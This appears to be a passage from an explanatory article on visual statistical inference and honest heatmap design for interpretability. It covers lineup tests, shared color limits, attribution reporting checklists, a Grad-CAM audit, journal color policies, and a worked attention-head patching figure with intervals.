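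Buja and colleagues print the inequality in reverse, but it must be "at least" to match their own example, where the probability is $0.05^K$ when everyone picks the real plot. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines it with "at least".

| Viewers | Picks required | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.6% |
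| 10 | 3 | 1.2% |

The researcher has to decide in advance how many viewers must pick correctly. If one correct pick from three viewers counted as success, the false-positive rate would be 14 percent. Testing ten figures with one viewer each would give a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive.

The formula also assumes that all the simulated plots are equally eye-catching. If one of them contains a striking cluster, many viewers may choose it. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, provide a calculation that allows for such differences.

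### What a lineup of heatmaps would test

The result depends on how the researcher simulates the data. Suppose a heatmap shows the average effects of 144 heads over 200 prompts, and the researcher thinks the strong heads cluster in the middle layers. Shuffling the scores among the heads 19 times produces suitable decoys, because only the positions of the scores change. A viewer who picks the real panel has found evidence that the arrangement isn't random.

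Shuffling the cells can't test whether any head has an effect, since the strongest cell is equally strong in every panel. To test that, the researcher could make each decoy by flipping a coin for each prompt, reversing the signs of all that prompt's scores if the coin lands heads, and averaging across prompts again. Effects that are consistent across prompts would mostly cancel in the decoys. This test assumes that without a real effect, positive and negative scores of the same size would be equally common.

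All 20 panels need the same color limits, computed from all 20 together. If the limits came from the real panel alone, that panel would always reach the end of the palette exactly, while the decoys might fall short or have many clipped cells, and a viewer could pick out the real panel for that reason. Mason and colleagues make a similar point about plots that give the real data a different color, since the design then creates the difference the viewer was supposed to find.

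A successful lineup doesn't mean that most readers will see the pattern. In one example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 people picked the real plot out of 20. By the formula above, the probability of that many correct picks by guessing is about 0.0002, yet five out of six people picked a different plot. The pattern may also be real even if the lineup fails. In *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (2010), Wickham, Cook and colleagues compare this to a court verdict, where a lack of evidence against the accused doesn't establish innocence.

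The main difficulty is finding viewers. Researchers can run the test on themselves only once, before they have seen the real heatmap, because afterward they might recognize it. A free R package from Wickham's *Tools for Graphical Inference* automates much of the remaining work by generating the decoys through shuffling or simulation.

When an ordinary statistical test exists, it is usually a better choice than a lineup. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) attributes this view to researchers who had themselves found that lineups could be about as sensitive as a t-test. An interval is enough to decide whether Head 2 has an effect, but a lineup suits a vaguer claim, such as "attention looks more scattered in the later layers".

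Lineups can also test display choices. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) explains that researchers can show the same data in different designs and compare how often people find the real plot. For example, half the viewers could see a lineup in jet and half in viridis, with the same scores and color limits.

Researchers who can't recruit anyone can still look at decoys before the real heatmap. Buja and colleagues call this exercise the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. Wickham and colleagues illustrate it with nine histograms that seem to show different patterns, including one with a peak around 70 percent accuracy, although all nine come from a flat distribution. Looking at ten heatmaps of pure noise first would show a researcher roughly how bright the brightest cell can be by chance.

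### The 2026 checklist and audit

Two recent papers propose reporting standards for attribution. One of them, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), contains a ten-item checklist for authors and reviewers. The second item requires authors to state whether they normalized, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recolored the attributions, or took their absolute values, before displaying them. Other items cover the baseline, the random seeds, the uncertainty and the result of a randomization test.

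The checklist is an improvement over a heatmap with no explanation, but an author could still write "normalized and clipped" without giving the limits or saying whether they were the same for every image. The paper's sample answer for integrated gradients lists only "pixel-level attribution" under the second item and doesn't mention the display. The checklist also excludes research on a model's internal components, so it doesn't cover patching heatmaps. It is a proposal that no research community has adopted as a standard.

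*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformer-based image models. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for feature maps that these models lack, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Only 26 papers justified their adaptation or cited one designed for transformers, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Wall, Wang and colleagues count well over 100 plausible ways to compute a map for a single standard model, and their example maps range from a clear outline of a dog to nearly the reverse.

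These are differences in what the researchers measured, so changing the palette could not remove them. They still let authors pick the most convincing picture, and 135 of the papers used Grad-CAM only for visualization. An author who chose both the calculation and the color limits by eye would have even more freedom to do so.

Wall and colleagues recommend that authors report the layer, the internal quantity, the output they differentiated, and how they combined and reshaped the results. They describe scaling each map to its own minimum and maximum as the typical last step, but their recommendations leave out color limits, clipping and the palette. Authors could follow every recommendation and still show a map with a maximum of 0.002 in the same colors as one with a maximum of 2.

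### Journal policies on color

Journal policies on figure colors mostly address the palette. Nature's formatting guidance discourages rainbow scales and encourages combinations that color-blind readers can tell apart. Copernicus, which publishes many geoscience journals, asks authors to check their figures with a color-blindness simulator. This check is more flexible because it tests the finished figure and can catch poor combinations that aren't on any list, but Nature's guidance is easier for an editor to enforce at a glance.

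Rules of this kind prevent some serious reading errors, but they do not cover color limits. A viridis heatmap with separate limits for every panel and no color bar could satisfy both policies. Journals could close much of this gap by requiring a numbered color bar and a statement of which panels share it.

### The four heads redrawn

To add intervals to the invented scores, suppose that each prompt is now a template with 200 variants and each score is an average over them. On prompt A, the standard errors are 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 for Heads 1 to 4, and on prompt B they are all 0.006. The table gives the scores with 95 percent intervals and the palette positions under the recommended rules, where 0.50 is white:

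| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, score | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | −0.30 (−0.69 to 0.09) |
| Prompt A, shared limits | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Prompt B, score | 0.040 (0.028 to 0.052) | 0.020 (0.008 to 0.032) | 0.010 (−0.002 to 0.022) | −0.010 (−0.022 to 0.002) |
| Prompt B, shared limits | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
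| Prompt B, magnified 20 times | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Head 4 has the second-strongest color on prompt A, but its interval includes zero. Head 1's effect on prompt B is nearly invisible with shared limits, yet its interval is well above zero. Outlining the cells whose intervals exclude zero shows both facts without changing any color. The figure would have three panels and this caption:

> **Effects of patching four attention heads.** Colors show the average change in logit difference (correct name minus incorrect name) after copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. Scores are fractions of the average gap between those runs, which is 4.1 logits for prompt A and 3.8 for prompt B. Averages cover 200 variants of each prompt. Red means the patch moved the output toward the clean answer, blue means away from it, and white means no change. The left and middle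 panels share limits of −0.80 and 0.80. The right panel repeats prompt B with limits of −0.04 and 0.04, so its colors can't be compared with those in the other panels. No score exceeds the limits. Black outlines mark effects whose 95 percent interval excludes zero, without correction for multiple comparisons. The supplementary file contains the unrounded scores for every variant.

Repeating a caption this long under every figure would be tedious. In a paper with 30 heatmaps, researchers can state the common settings once in the methods section, as long as they keep the color bar on each figure and note any exceptions in its caption.
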